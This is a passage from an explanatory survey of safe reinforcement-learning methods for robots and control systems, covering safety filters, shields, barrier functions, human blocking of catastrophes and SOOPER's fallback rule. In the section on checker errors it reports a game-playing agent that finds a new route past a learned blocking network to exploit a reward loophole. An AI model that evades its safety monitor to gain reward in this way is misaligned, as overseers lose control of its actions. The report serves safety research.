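3. If the prediction is acceptable, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise the filter substitutes either the safe action closest to the proposal or an action from a backup policy.

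A filter can prevent even the first violation, but only if its checker can already detect the danger. Filters differ mainly in how the checker gets that ability.

### Changing the action as little as possible

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted agents that could learn to run physical plants, such as the cooling system of a data centre, without ever crossing a limit. Their filter, the safety layer, watches a safety signal, which is a measured quantity such as a temperature. It predicts the signal one step ahead as

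*c* + *g*ᵀ*a*,

where *c* is the current reading and *a* is the action, written as a list of numbers. The list *g* gives the effect of each part of the action on the signal, and a small neural network computes it from the current state.

If the policy proposes *μ* and the limit is *C*, the safety layer looks for the *a* that

minimises ½‖*a* − *μ*‖² subject to *c* + *g*ᵀ*a* ≤ *C*.

A proposal that meets the limit goes through unchanged. For any other proposal, the shortest way to lower the predicted signal is to move directly against *g*, so *a* = *μ* − λ*g* for some positive λ. The smallest sufficient change brings the prediction exactly to the limit. Setting *c* + *g*ᵀ(*μ* − λ*g*) equal to *C* gives

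λ = (*c* + *g*ᵀ*μ* − *C*) / *g*ᵀ*g*.

Suppose the current reading is 0.6, the limit is 0.8, and only the first part of the action affects the signal, so that the predicted signal is 0.6 + 0.5*a*₁. The proposed action (1, 0.2) gives a predicted signal of 1.1, which is 0.3 over the limit. Since *g*ᵀ*g* is 0.25, λ is 1.2, and the first part of the action becomes 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. The machine carries out (0.4, 0.2). If both parts affected the signal, with *g* = (0.4, 0.3), the safety layer would change both and send about (0.58, −0.11).

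When there are several limits, the safety layer computes a λ for each and corrects only for the largest. The correction is exact if at most one limit is binding at a time, an assumption Dalal and colleagues considered reasonable for obstacles because one is usually nearest. The signal also has to change gradually, so Safety Gym's default cost would be a poor choice because it stays at 0 until the robot is already inside a hazard.

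Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball follows a target inside a bounded region, and in the other two, a spaceship must reach a target without touching the walls. They trained ten agents with the safety layer on each task, and none violated a limit. Agents that were instead penalized for approaching the boundaries kept violating the limits. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing, which ended their episodes.

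However, the network behind *g* first learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, any of which could end in a violation. Dalal and colleagues argue that a real plant often already has such data, along with a cautious controller that takes over when a reading gets too high. If the data don't exist, someone has to collect them, and any violations during collection also count as harm.

### Shields

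A filter that looks only one step ahead may act too late. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before the edge. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) do the planning before learning starts. The designer writes safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the valve never closes within three seconds of opening", and supplies a rough model of how the environment can respond to each action.

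A program then treats the problem as a game in which the environment can make any move the model allows. The program finds every state from which the controller can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The resulting filter, called a shield, blocks any action that could lead out of this set of states.

One example is a shield for a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. After each switch, the valve has to keep its position for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before the valve can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing it could drain 3 litres, so when the level is low the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres. A program derived both thresholds in less than a second from a game with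 602 states.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe action. In the experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, which included a simulated car and an Atari game, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training.

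### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives each state a number *h*(*s*) that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter accepts an action only if

*h*(*s*ₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) *h*(*s*ₜ),

where α is a constant above 0 and no greater than 1.

Suppose *h* is a robot's distance from a wall in metres, and α is 0.1. In one step, the robot may get at most 0.1 metres closer from 1 metre away, and at most 0.05 metres closer from 0.5 metres away. After *k* steps, its distance is at least 0.9ᵏ times its starting distance, so it never reaches the wall. If α were 1, the robot could go all the way to the wall in a single step.

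A valid *h* is hard to find because every state that counts as safe must offer an action that satisfies the inequality. Distance to the wall works as *h* if the robot can stop instantly. But a robot that moves at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. When it is 1 metre from the wall, its distance is still positive, but it can't avoid a crash. Subtracting the stopping distance gives an *h* of −1, which correctly marks the state as unsafe, but the designer has to know how quickly the robot can brake.

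If the equations of motion are unknown, an algorithm can learn them from recorded data before the agent starts exploring. In *CAPSULE*, Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) train several neural networks to predict the next state, then apply the barrier inequality to a pessimistic version of their average prediction. They report returns comparable to those of existing methods, with significantly fewer violations, on tasks that include Safety Gymnasium.

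However, the safety margin averages the noise that each network predicts and ignores how much their predictions differ. Large differences are a common sign that the agent has gone beyond its data, so the margin may be too small in unfamiliar states, where it matters most.

### Safety critics and recovery policies

A safety critic is a learned estimate of future danger. Hans and colleagues used a similar estimate, of the worst future reward, for their gas turbine. A second policy, the recovery policy, learns only to stay safe and takes control when the critic's estimate crosses a threshold.

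In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a critic and a recovery policy for the Car robot. The designer supplied only a measure of clearance, the distance to the nearest wall or pillar minus 2 centimetres.

They also built a stricter filter that does not rely on the critic's estimate. It simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the recovery policy, and accepts the action only if the robot comes safely to a stop. A stationary robot stays safe in their tasks because nothing else moves. This check needs an accurate simulator of the robot's motion, which is easy to provide when the robot is also simulated.

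### A person who blocks dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn Atari games and block any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. Some dangers are easier to recognise than to define, and here the person could define a catastrophe by deciding what to block. In Pong, a catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own barriers.

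After 4.5 hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. Saunders and colleagues set it to block uncertain cases, since a needless block does much less harm than a missed catastrophe. The agents learned both games without a catastrophe, whereas unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 in each. The Pong network also worked on other agents, including one that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone.

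In all these cases, changing the action at the last moment was enough to avert the catastrophe. A person could not have kept the Pong agent from losing a point this way, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

Human time is the main obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the time per frame, the number of frames per catastrophic attempt, and the number of such attempts needed to train the network. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Training the network takes more human time once the agent has learned some caution, because the agent then attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of watching.

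*UniIntervene++* (2026) shifts more of this work to a second learning agent, which decides when to step in, what to do and when to return control. A person remains as a backup.

### What each filter has to know

| Filter | What it needs before learning starts | What replaces an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | A measurable safety signal, and records of how actions change it | The nearest action predicted to meet the limit |
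| Shield | Formal safety rules, and a model that includes every way the environment may respond | An action that keeps the rules whatever the environment does |
| Control barrier function | A valid *h*, and a known or learned model of the motion | The nearest action that satisfies the inequality |
| Safety critic | A definition of failure, and somewhere to practise, such as a simulator | The recovery policy's action |
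| Human blocking | A person who can recognise the danger, and enough time to react | A safe action that the person specifies |

### Does filtering reduce performance?

Oh and colleagues prove that an ideal safety filter doesn't lower the best return an agent can reach. Many researchers have assumed that it does, because a filter narrows exploration, and a policy that doesn't account for the filter may keep proposing forbidden actions and swing back and forth as the filter overrides them.

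Their proof concerns the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever with probability 1. An action is safe if it cannot lead out of this set. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action, and it leaves every safe proposal unchanged. The theorem has three parts:

- The agent never fails during training, whichever learning algorithm it uses.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place.
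- If the learned policy is within ε of the best return attainable with the filter, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best return that any perfectly safe policy could earn.

The proof works because a perfect filter can output every safe action and no others. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action, so the two problems have the same optimal value.

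The theorem requires that training starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the filter, the rewards and the environment's responses stay the same over time. The learning algorithm must still explore enough to satisfy its own conditions for convergence. The theorem does not cover how quickly the agent learns.

The comparison is also only with other policies that never fail. Requiring that a policy never fail can still lower the return. The delivery robot's return is 2.5 lower under this requirement than with a budget of 25.

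Oh and colleagues tested the theory with the Car robot in Safety-Gymnasium, training five agents per method for 100,000 steps on a Goal task and 150,000 on a task of driving fast around a circle. Agents with the simulation-based filter had no violations on either task. Those with the critic-based filter had some, but fewer than agents trained with CPO or with an ordinary algorithm whose episodes ended at the first violation. Both filtered versions matched or exceeded the final return of the alternatives, and the simulation-based filter clearly had the highest return on the circle task.

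These results support the theorem, but the tasks were easier than Safety Gym's originals because the walls and pillars never moved between episodes. The count of zero also excludes the earlier training of the recovery policy, which took 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the Goal task. That policy learned to avoid collisions by trial and error in the simulator, so it very probably had many. Oh and colleagues chose the critic-based filter's threshold by running the experiment with several values and comparing returns and violations, which a designer could not safely do on a real machine.

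### What an overcautious filter costs

The theorem does not cover filters that block some safe actions. MASE, the algorithm that Wachi and colleagues propose along with their emergency-stop assumption, can block such actions. It estimates each action's safety cost, with a margin of error, and permits the action only if the estimate plus the margin is within the current limit. With a limit of 0.1 and an estimate of 0.05, a margin of 0.04 lets the action through, but a margin of 0.08 blocks it, even if its true safety cost is within the limit.

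If no action passes, the agent makes an emergency stop and returns to the start. It also receives a penalty for the previous action, which led to the dead end. The penalty is a constant divided by the smallest margin among the available actions, so it is small early in training, when many stops are unnecessary, and large once the estimates are precise. The agent thus learns to avoid dead ends without first violating the limit.

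Wachi and colleagues tested MASE in PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 with a limit of 20 on each episode's total cost. MASE stayed within the limit in every episode, including during training, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian repeatedly exceeded it. But its final return was lower than theirs. Wachi and colleagues attribute this to overly wide margins and to stops that cut exploration short.

The test depends heavily on the emergency stop. Each step uses at most 1 unit of the 20-unit budget, so MASE permits every action while at least 1 unit remains. Once the budget is used up, almost any uncertainty about the next step triggers a stop. The robot can therefore enter hazards freely for a while, and the stop then takes it off the course before it exceeds the limit.

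### When the checker is wrong

A filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its predictions. In the safety layer example, suppose the true effect of the first part of the action is 0.8 per unit instead of the predicted 0.5. The corrected action (0.4, 0.2) then produces a signal of 0.92, above the limit of 0.8.

A shield can fail more abruptly. If a pipe bursts and the water tank loses 3 litres a second, which the model rules out, the shield treats every action as safe from then on. This happens because Alshiekh and colleagues count every such case as a win for the controller, since the shield has to work only where the model is correct.

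Errors in the filter are more dangerous when the agent is learning, because an agent that gains reward from a forbidden outcome will tend to find the cases the filter misses. Saunders and colleagues saw this in the game Road Runner, where they counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. The agent could replay part of that level by dying at the right moment, which earned it more points than it could score on the next level. Their blocking network prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its pursuer. The network was probably trained on too few examples of that position to recognise the danger.

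Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 frames of training data. With the retrained network, the death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, or one death in every 10,000 frames. The rate for an agent with no oversight was 0.005. Because some deaths still occurred, a filter that looks reliable early in training may need to be checked again as the policy changes.

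### A policy that never learns caution

A filter can also keep the policy from learning to be safe. If the filter always replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, and the agent receives the safe action's reward, the agent is not penalised for proposing the dangerous action. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training. They do so even when the agent is penalised for unsafe proposals, because a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy no longer makes them.

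Saunders and colleagues found that their Pong agent, despite receiving a penalty, kept attempting the forbidden move about once in 100 episodes long after it had mastered the game. It sometimes gave such a move a probability as high as 0.3. When they switched learning off, the attempts fell to about a quarter of their former rate, which suggests that the agent kept forgetting the danger as it learned other things.

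Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured what happens when the filter is removed. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles, using a barrier filter, a penalty for proposals that the filter would correct, both, or neither. These are the success rates over 1,000 random courses:

| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
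| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter looked almost perfect while the filter was active. Without the filter, it drove worse than a policy with no safety training, probably because it had never experienced a collision and had come to depend on the corrections. A policy trained with the penalty alone was almost as cautious as one trained with both the penalty and the filter. The filter mainly prevented violations during training.

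Yang and colleagues used the combined method to train the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation. They then ran the real robot without a filter, because noisy sensors make it hard to estimate the robot's state accurately enough for one. The robot steered around obstacles even when following its commands would have caused a collision. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, on which it caught its feet and stumbled when running a policy trained without the barrier method. These demonstrations show that the safer behaviour learned in simulation can carry over to hardware, but they do not measure how often it fails. Running without the filter also removes the safety guarantee, and in the simulated navigation test, the best policy still failed on 7.3% of courses without its filter.

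### When no safe action is left

A filter can choose only actions the machine can perform. Suppose the signal in the safety layer example has already reached 1.4, and the first part of the action cannot go below −1. The formula gives −1.2, which is out of range, and even at −1 the next reading is 0.9, still above the limit of 0.8.

Dalal and colleagues reduce this risk by starting to correct early. In a corridor 1 unit wide, their spaceship's safety layer intervenes 0.05 units before the wall, which leaves some room for momentum. When no action satisfies the barrier inequality, CAPSULE relaxes it, with a heavy penalty per unit of relaxation, so that the filter always returns the least bad action it can find. This is sensible in an emergency, but the agent has no hard constraint while the inequality is relaxed.

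*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists deadlock among the open problems for barrier filters. A robot can get into a deadlock when a pillar stands directly between it and its goal. The policy proposes driving straight ahead, and the filter substitutes the nearest safe action, which is to slow down and eventually stop. Going around the pillar would also be safe, but it is further from the proposed action, so the filter never selects it and the robot never reaches its goal.

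A backup policy can avoid the dead end if the filter hands over control while the backup can still succeed. The simulation-based filter of Oh and colleagues checks whether it can before every action, but its backup had to learn from 2 million steps in a simulator. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, instead falls back on a safe prior policy that is available from the start.

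## Exploring outward from behaviour known to be safe

Several algorithms start from a small range of safe behaviour and use what they learn there to extend it, whereas most safety filters rely on knowledge of danger obtained before learning starts. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives an example of people exploring safely in a similar way. A novice with a radio-controlled helicopter lifts it slightly off the ground and puts it straight back down, and tries the steering only at heights from which the helicopter would survive a sudden shutdown.

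### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel define safe exploration as exploration from which the agent can return. Few physical systems satisfy the assumption, made in much of the theory, that an agent can recover from every mistake. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot take off again, and a skier who descends into a valley without a lift cannot get back up.

Their definition starts with a home state and a safety level δ, such as 0.98. Someone may recall the agent at a random moment. The agent's policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then get it home with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works.

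The agent must have one return policy that works across the possibilities. Suppose it knows that one of two doors leads home and the other locks behind it, but not which is which. A way home certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

Planning with an average of the possible models can be just as misleading. Suppose a lift either always works or never works, with equal probability. In the averaged model, the lift works on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying is sure to get home eventually, but in reality the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck for ever.

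Determining whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so the algorithm checks a stricter condition that it can compute quickly. This may rule out some safe policies, but every policy it accepts is δ-safe if the agent's beliefs about the environment are sound.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a simulated rover, using elevation data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. An ordinary exploration algorithm soon drove it into a crater, where it got stuck and could learn little more. Their algorithm helped the rover avoid such traps, so it learned more than twice as much about the terrain with δ at 0.98 and about 11 times as much with δ at 0.70.

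### Reversible harm and irreversible good

The ability to return to an earlier state is a poor definition of safety on its own. For example, a factory robot can hit a worker and then move its arm back to the starting position. If the state records only the arm's position, the blow counts as safe under this definition.

The designer could add the worker's health to the state, so that an injury would prevent a return to an earlier state. But if the state also records the widgets, the same rule forbids the robot from gluing two parts together, which is its job. If the state described the world completely, no earlier state could ever be reached again, if only because machines wear out. The designer therefore has to decide which changes matter, which requires a separate judgement about harm.

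Moldovan and Abbeel's framework allows additional constraints, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a predefined safe region. Requiring a return route is still useful alongside other constraints, because an agent that gets stuck cannot finish its task or learn much more. But the agent also needs a way to tell which states are safe before it visits them.

### Certifying the neighbours of a safe point

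Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced the SafeOpt algorithm in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It explores outward from known safe choices by assuming that similar choices have similar results. It is for problems in which each trial is a separate choice, such as a setting for a medical device. The user supplies at least one safe choice to start from and a limit on how quickly safety can change between neighbouring choices.

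Suppose the choices are positions on a line, and a position is safe if its safety margin is at least zero. The margin is 1.0 at position 0 and changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. The margin at position 2 is therefore at least 1.0 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the agent can certify all positions up to 2 without visiting them.

The agent then tries position 2 and measures a margin of 0.8, well above the worst case. From there, the margin takes at least 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 units to fall to zero, so the certified region now extends to 3.6. Each good measurement near the edge can extend the region further.

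The limit of 0.5 has to be correct. If the margin can really change by 0.7 per unit, it could be as low as −0.4 at position 2, and the agent's first step outward might violate the safety constraint.

Real measurements are also noisy. SafeOpt handles this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and a range of uncertainty for every position. The range is wider far from the data. The agent uses the bottom of the range to certify neighbours. If the measurement of 0.8 could be too high by 0.1, the agent assumes 0.7 and certifies positions only up to 3.4.

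In SafeOpt, the same quantity measures both safety and performance, and the agent must find a high value without ever trying a choice below the threshold. At each step it considers the certified choices that might be the best and those that might enlarge the certified region, and tries the one whose value is most uncertain. A choice near the edge of the region may perform poorly but open the way to better ones, so a simpler method that always tried the most promising certified choice sometimes got stuck.

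Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe choice and gets close to the best choice it can safely reach. The proof assumes that the unknown function is smooth in a sense that matches the Gaussian process, and that the limit set on how fast the function can change is correct.

SafeOpt was also tested on recorded film ratings, where a suggestion was unsafe if the user rated the film below the average of all ratings. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four suggestions were all safe, while the fourth suggestion from an algorithm without the safety rule, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was unsafe. Across all the film tests, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe suggestions. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies the same method to the controller of a flying robot, starting from settings that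 already work safely.

### A safe region beyond a gap

SafeOpt cannot cross a dangerous gap. Suppose the margin on the line falls to zero at position 5, stays negative until position 6, and is positive from there on. Because the margin changes by at most 0.5 per unit, at any position *x* below 5 it is at most 0.5 × (5 − *x*). Even a perfect measurement there cannot show that any position beyond 5 is safe, so the agent will never find the best choice if it is at position 8.

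No algorithm with the same information could do better, for the same reason that the robot arm could not tell which factory it was in without making the swing. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best choice in the reachable region, not the best overall. *GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt to search for the global optimum. Crossing a gap safely requires further protection, such as a way to abort a trial before it does harm.

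### Safe, reachable and returnable

SafeOpt can move directly to any choice it has certified as safe, but a rover has to pass through other states on the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore combines certifying neighbours with Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to return. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a state only if it can certify the state as safe, reach it from the states already in its safe set, and return from it through safe states. It then picks the most uncertain state that could enlarge the safe set and takes the shortest safe path there.

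Their test used an area of Mars measuring 120 metres by 70, with a hill too steep for the rover to climb and a crater that it could not leave. They compared SafeMDP with versions that lacked one of the requirements:

- Without the return requirement, the rover quickly reached a place from which it had no safe path onward.
- Without the safety requirement, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. It did check that it could return, but its model of movement treated every slope as passable.
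- With both requirements, it explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move.

The result supports using reversibility alongside a safety limit. Turchetta and colleagues used narrower uncertainty ranges than their theorem requires, so the result does not test the full guarantee. They chose ranges that aim for safety at each step because guaranteeing safety over the entire run makes the rover very cautious.

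### When the agent does not know what its actions do

In SafeMDP, the agent is given the result of each move and has to learn only whether the move is safe. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) considers agents that also have to learn how their actions affect the system. An example is an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor must keep upright. If the pole tilts too far, the motor is too weak to bring it back.

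They define safety as staying in the region of attraction, the set of states from which the current policy always brings the system back to its goal. To find part of this region, they use a Lyapunov function, which assigns zero to the goal and a positive number to every other state, like height in a bowl. If the policy lowers this number at every step from every state where it is at or below some threshold, the system cannot leave that set of states and must eventually settle at the goal.

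The function *x*² can serve as the Lyapunov function for a simplified pendulum whose tilt from upright is *x*. The agent's model predicts that the policy halves the tilt at each step, but the prediction may be wrong by up to 0.3*x*². In the worst case, the next tilt is 0.5*x* + 0.3*x*². This is smaller than *x* whenever *x* is below about 1.67, so the agent can certify tilts below this limit. If more data reduce the possible error to 0.2*x*², the limit rises to 2.5.

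The agent can try any action whose worst predicted result lies inside the certified region, because the policy can recover from there. With the region ending at 1.67, it may try a push that will probably produce a tilt of 1.2 and at worst 1.5, but it must wait until the region has grown to try one that could produce a tilt of 2. Among the permitted actions, it chooses the one whose result is most uncertain, then uses the new data to improve the model and the policy.

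Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this procedure never leaves the true region of attraction. They also prove that it eventually explores as much as an ideal learner could from the same starting point. The designer must supply a Lyapunov function and a policy that is stable near the goal, and the system must respond smoothly to changes in state and action.

They tested a practical version, which keeps the safety guarantee in principle but not the exploration guarantee, on a simulated pendulum. The initial model had the wrong mass and ignored friction. The pendulum never fell, and after 50 measurements the certified region was much larger and the policy performed far better.

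The method is hard to scale because it checks the Lyapunov condition on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per dimension, a pendulum described by its angle and speed needs 10,000 points, while a robot described by six numbers needs a trillion. Wendl and colleagues add that the method relies on someone resetting the system at every time step. Stability also doesn't prevent many harms, since a pole can hit somebody's hand and still return to upright.

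### Letting violations happen in imagination

A robot that sees through a camera cannot check every possible image. It can instead try out actions in a world model, as LAMBDA does. A world model is usually a set of neural networks that predict what will follow each action, including the reward and cost.

*SafeDreamer* gives two ways to use such a model. In one, the agent plans afresh at each step:

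1. It compresses the camera image into a compact description of the current state.
2. It imagines many sequences of actions and predicts the return and cost of each.
3. If enough sequences meet the budget, it keeps those with the highest return among them. Otherwise, it keeps those with the lowest cost.
4. It generates new sequences similar to the ones it kept, repeats the process several times, and carries out only the first action of the resulting plan.

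The planner predicts only a short way ahead, so it scales the predicted cost up to a full episode. A cost of 1 over 15 imagined steps corresponds to about 67 over 1,000 steps, well above a budget of 25. The other version trains a policy on imagined runs of 15 steps, with a Lagrangian penalty on cost. It can act faster because it does not plan at every step.

The version with a trained policy achieved the large reduction in cost relative to LAMBDA mentioned earlier. In PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer also matched the return of DreamerV3, a related algorithm that ignores cost, while keeping cost almost at zero. In PointPush1, the trained policy learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the middle of the box and push it quickly. The step-by-step planner had trouble discovering this, but it earned more reward in PointButton1, perhaps because it could predict where the moving obstacles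 would go.

These results show that an agent can be both safe and effective at the end of training, but the training itself is not safe, because the world model, like a Lagrangian method, has to learn about danger from real experience.

ActSafe, by As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), addresses this by tracking how uncertain its model is. It plans optimistically about what it might discover, so it explores where the model is uncertain, but pessimistically about safety, so it avoids places that might violate a constraint. The researchers prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the algorithm stays safe while learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. They also report that a practical version, which can learn from camera images, stayed safe on standard benchmarks and achieved state-of-the-art performance on tasks that are hard to explore.

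ActSafe first explores without regard to reward, to enlarge the set of policies it can certify as safe, and only then concentrates on the task. Wendl and colleagues, who include ActSafe's first author, Yarden As, point out that it can therefore perform very badly during learning, although its final policy may be good.

### How SOOPER decides when to fall back

In January 2026, Wendl and colleagues introduced SOOPER, which learns the task and enlarges its safe range at the same time. It starts with a safe prior policy, which may come from a simulator or recorded data. This policy can be slow or clumsy, but it must keep expected cost within the budget. SOOPER also learns a world model and a new policy intended to outperform the prior one.

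Before each action, SOOPER estimates what would happen if it took the new policy's proposed action and then followed the prior policy for the rest of the episode. It makes this estimate pessimistic by replacing the predicted cost *c* at each future step with

*c* + *w*σ,

where σ measures the model's uncertainty at that step and *w* is a weight. Let *Q* be the expected discounted sum of these increased costs. SOOPER accepts the proposed action at step *t* only if

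*C*ₜ + γᵗ*Q* < *d*,

where *C*ₜ is the discounted cost already incurred in the episode and *d* is the budget. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action.

Suppose a robot with a cost budget of 25 has already incurred a cost of 15, ignoring discounting, and is considering a shortcut. The model predicts that entering the shortcut and then following the prior policy would add 4, and uncertainty adds another 8. The total is 27, so the prior policy takes over. After the robot has gathered more data nearby, uncertainty might add only 3, which brings the total to 22, and the robot may enter the shortcut.

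The rule resembles a filter with a backup policy, but it compares the cost of a whole episode with a budget. An agent that has had few violations so far can take an action that the prior policy would never choose, as long as the prior policy could still finish the episode within budget.

### Optimistic planning

SOOPER trains its new policy inside the world model, where it can try unsafe actions freely. When an imagined action would trigger the switch to the prior policy, the imagined episode ends and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the return the prior policy would have earned from that point.

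Suppose a car has to get past some tyres to reach a goal. If it drives too close to them, the prior policy takes over and follows a long detour with a return of 5. Another route past the tyres doesn't trigger the switch and has a return of 8, so the car learns to take it. If every other route had a return below 5, the car would do better to let the prior policy drive. Switching policies this way turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one in which episodes can end early, which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve.

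Wendl and colleagues tested what happens without the early endings. In a pole-balancing task and a simulated racing task, the agent continued to incur high costs because its training included no signal that the prior policy would have to intervene.

The planner also adds a bonus proportional to σ to the reward, so the agent seeks out situations that its model predicts poorly. Visiting them reduces σ, which lowers the pessimistic cost estimate and lets the agent accept more actions. SOOPER thus expands its safe range, much as a measurement at position 2 let the agent on the line go further. Because the bonus and the task reward form a single objective, SOOPER needs no separate exploration phase.

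### What the theorems guarantee

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER's expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof combines the pessimistic estimate with the switching rule. As long as the estimate is at least as high as the true expected cost, the rule prevents the agent from taking any action after which the prior policy would exceed the budget on average.

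They also limit the total reward that the agent loses by having to learn. The regret of an episode is the difference between the expected return of the best safe policy and that of the policy the agent actually runs. Over *N* episodes, the total regret grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) √*N*,

where Γ measures how much the agent could still learn about the system from the data it collects. If Γ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would at most double this limit, so the average regret per episode would halve. In fact Γ also grows with *N*. The average is sure to shrink towards zero only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of *N*, which requires a system with a fairly simple structure.

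Both theorems depend on several assumptions:

- The prior policy is safe under every version of the system that the initial model considers plausible.
- The system, the reward and the cost all change smoothly, at rates whose upper limits the designer knows.
- Random disturbances follow a bell curve and simply add to the next state.
- The model's uncertainty ranges contain the true behaviour of the system, with high probability.

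The last assumption is the hardest to check in practice. For complex tasks, SOOPER estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks. If they all make the same mistake, the disagreement is small and the pessimistic estimate may be too low.

Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only expected cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the budget. Wendl and colleagues identify high-probability limits on particular states as future work.

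### Simulation tests

Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in one version of a simulation and continued learning in another with different physics, to imitate the move from a simulator to a real machine. The five tasks included simulated walking robots, a race car and a Safety Gym navigation course. They compared SOOPER with CRPO, with a Lagrangian method, and with SAILR, an earlier algorithm that also falls back on a backup policy. All the methods started from the same prior policies.

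SOOPER was the only method that met the limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, its final performance matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit. The measurements were usually averages over 128 runs of the current policy, so they test the limit on average cost but provide little information about the worst individual runs.

In another test, they trained a prior policy for PointGoal1 entirely from 2 million recorded steps. SOOPER then improved on it without exceeding the limit and outperformed the other methods. As with the safety layer, these results do not count any violations that occurred while the steps were being recorded.

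The prior policy also helped the agent learn the task. When Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in PointGoal1, a prior policy trained on larger goals still led the robot to roughly the right places. With this policy as its fallback, SOOPER learned faster than an agent whose fallback was to brake. Agents that trained their new policy from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even when they had a safe fallback.

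SOOPER assumes that random disturbances follow a bell curve and simply add to the next state, but it also worked in a test where they did neither. Wendl and colleagues disturbed the robots' actions by random amounts of up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks with no loss of performance, because the prior policies were cautious enough to handle disturbances they had not encountered in training.

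### Learning on a real race car

Wendl and colleagues then let SOOPER learn on a small remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, choosing a new action 60 times a second despite delays in its controls and in the system that tracked its position. The cost of a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy, so hitting a tyre at speed counted for more than brushing against it. Leaving the test area also incurred a cost.

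The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs with different seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled this policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout learning. The experiment is good evidence that the method can work on fast hardware that behaves differently from the simulator. But the reported results are averages over five runs on one course, which is too little data to estimate how often rare failures would occur.

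The researchers repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, or about ten minutes. SOOPER again improved on the prior policy while staying within the limit. The simulator-trained policy had collected this data, so the new prior policy still depended indirectly on a simulator.

SOOPER still learns in episodes, and the car returns to a starting position after each one. This is easy to arrange with a small car in a laboratory, but a robot at work may have to continue from wherever it ends up after a mistake. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single uninterrupted run as an open problem.

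## What later benchmarks and stricter tests found

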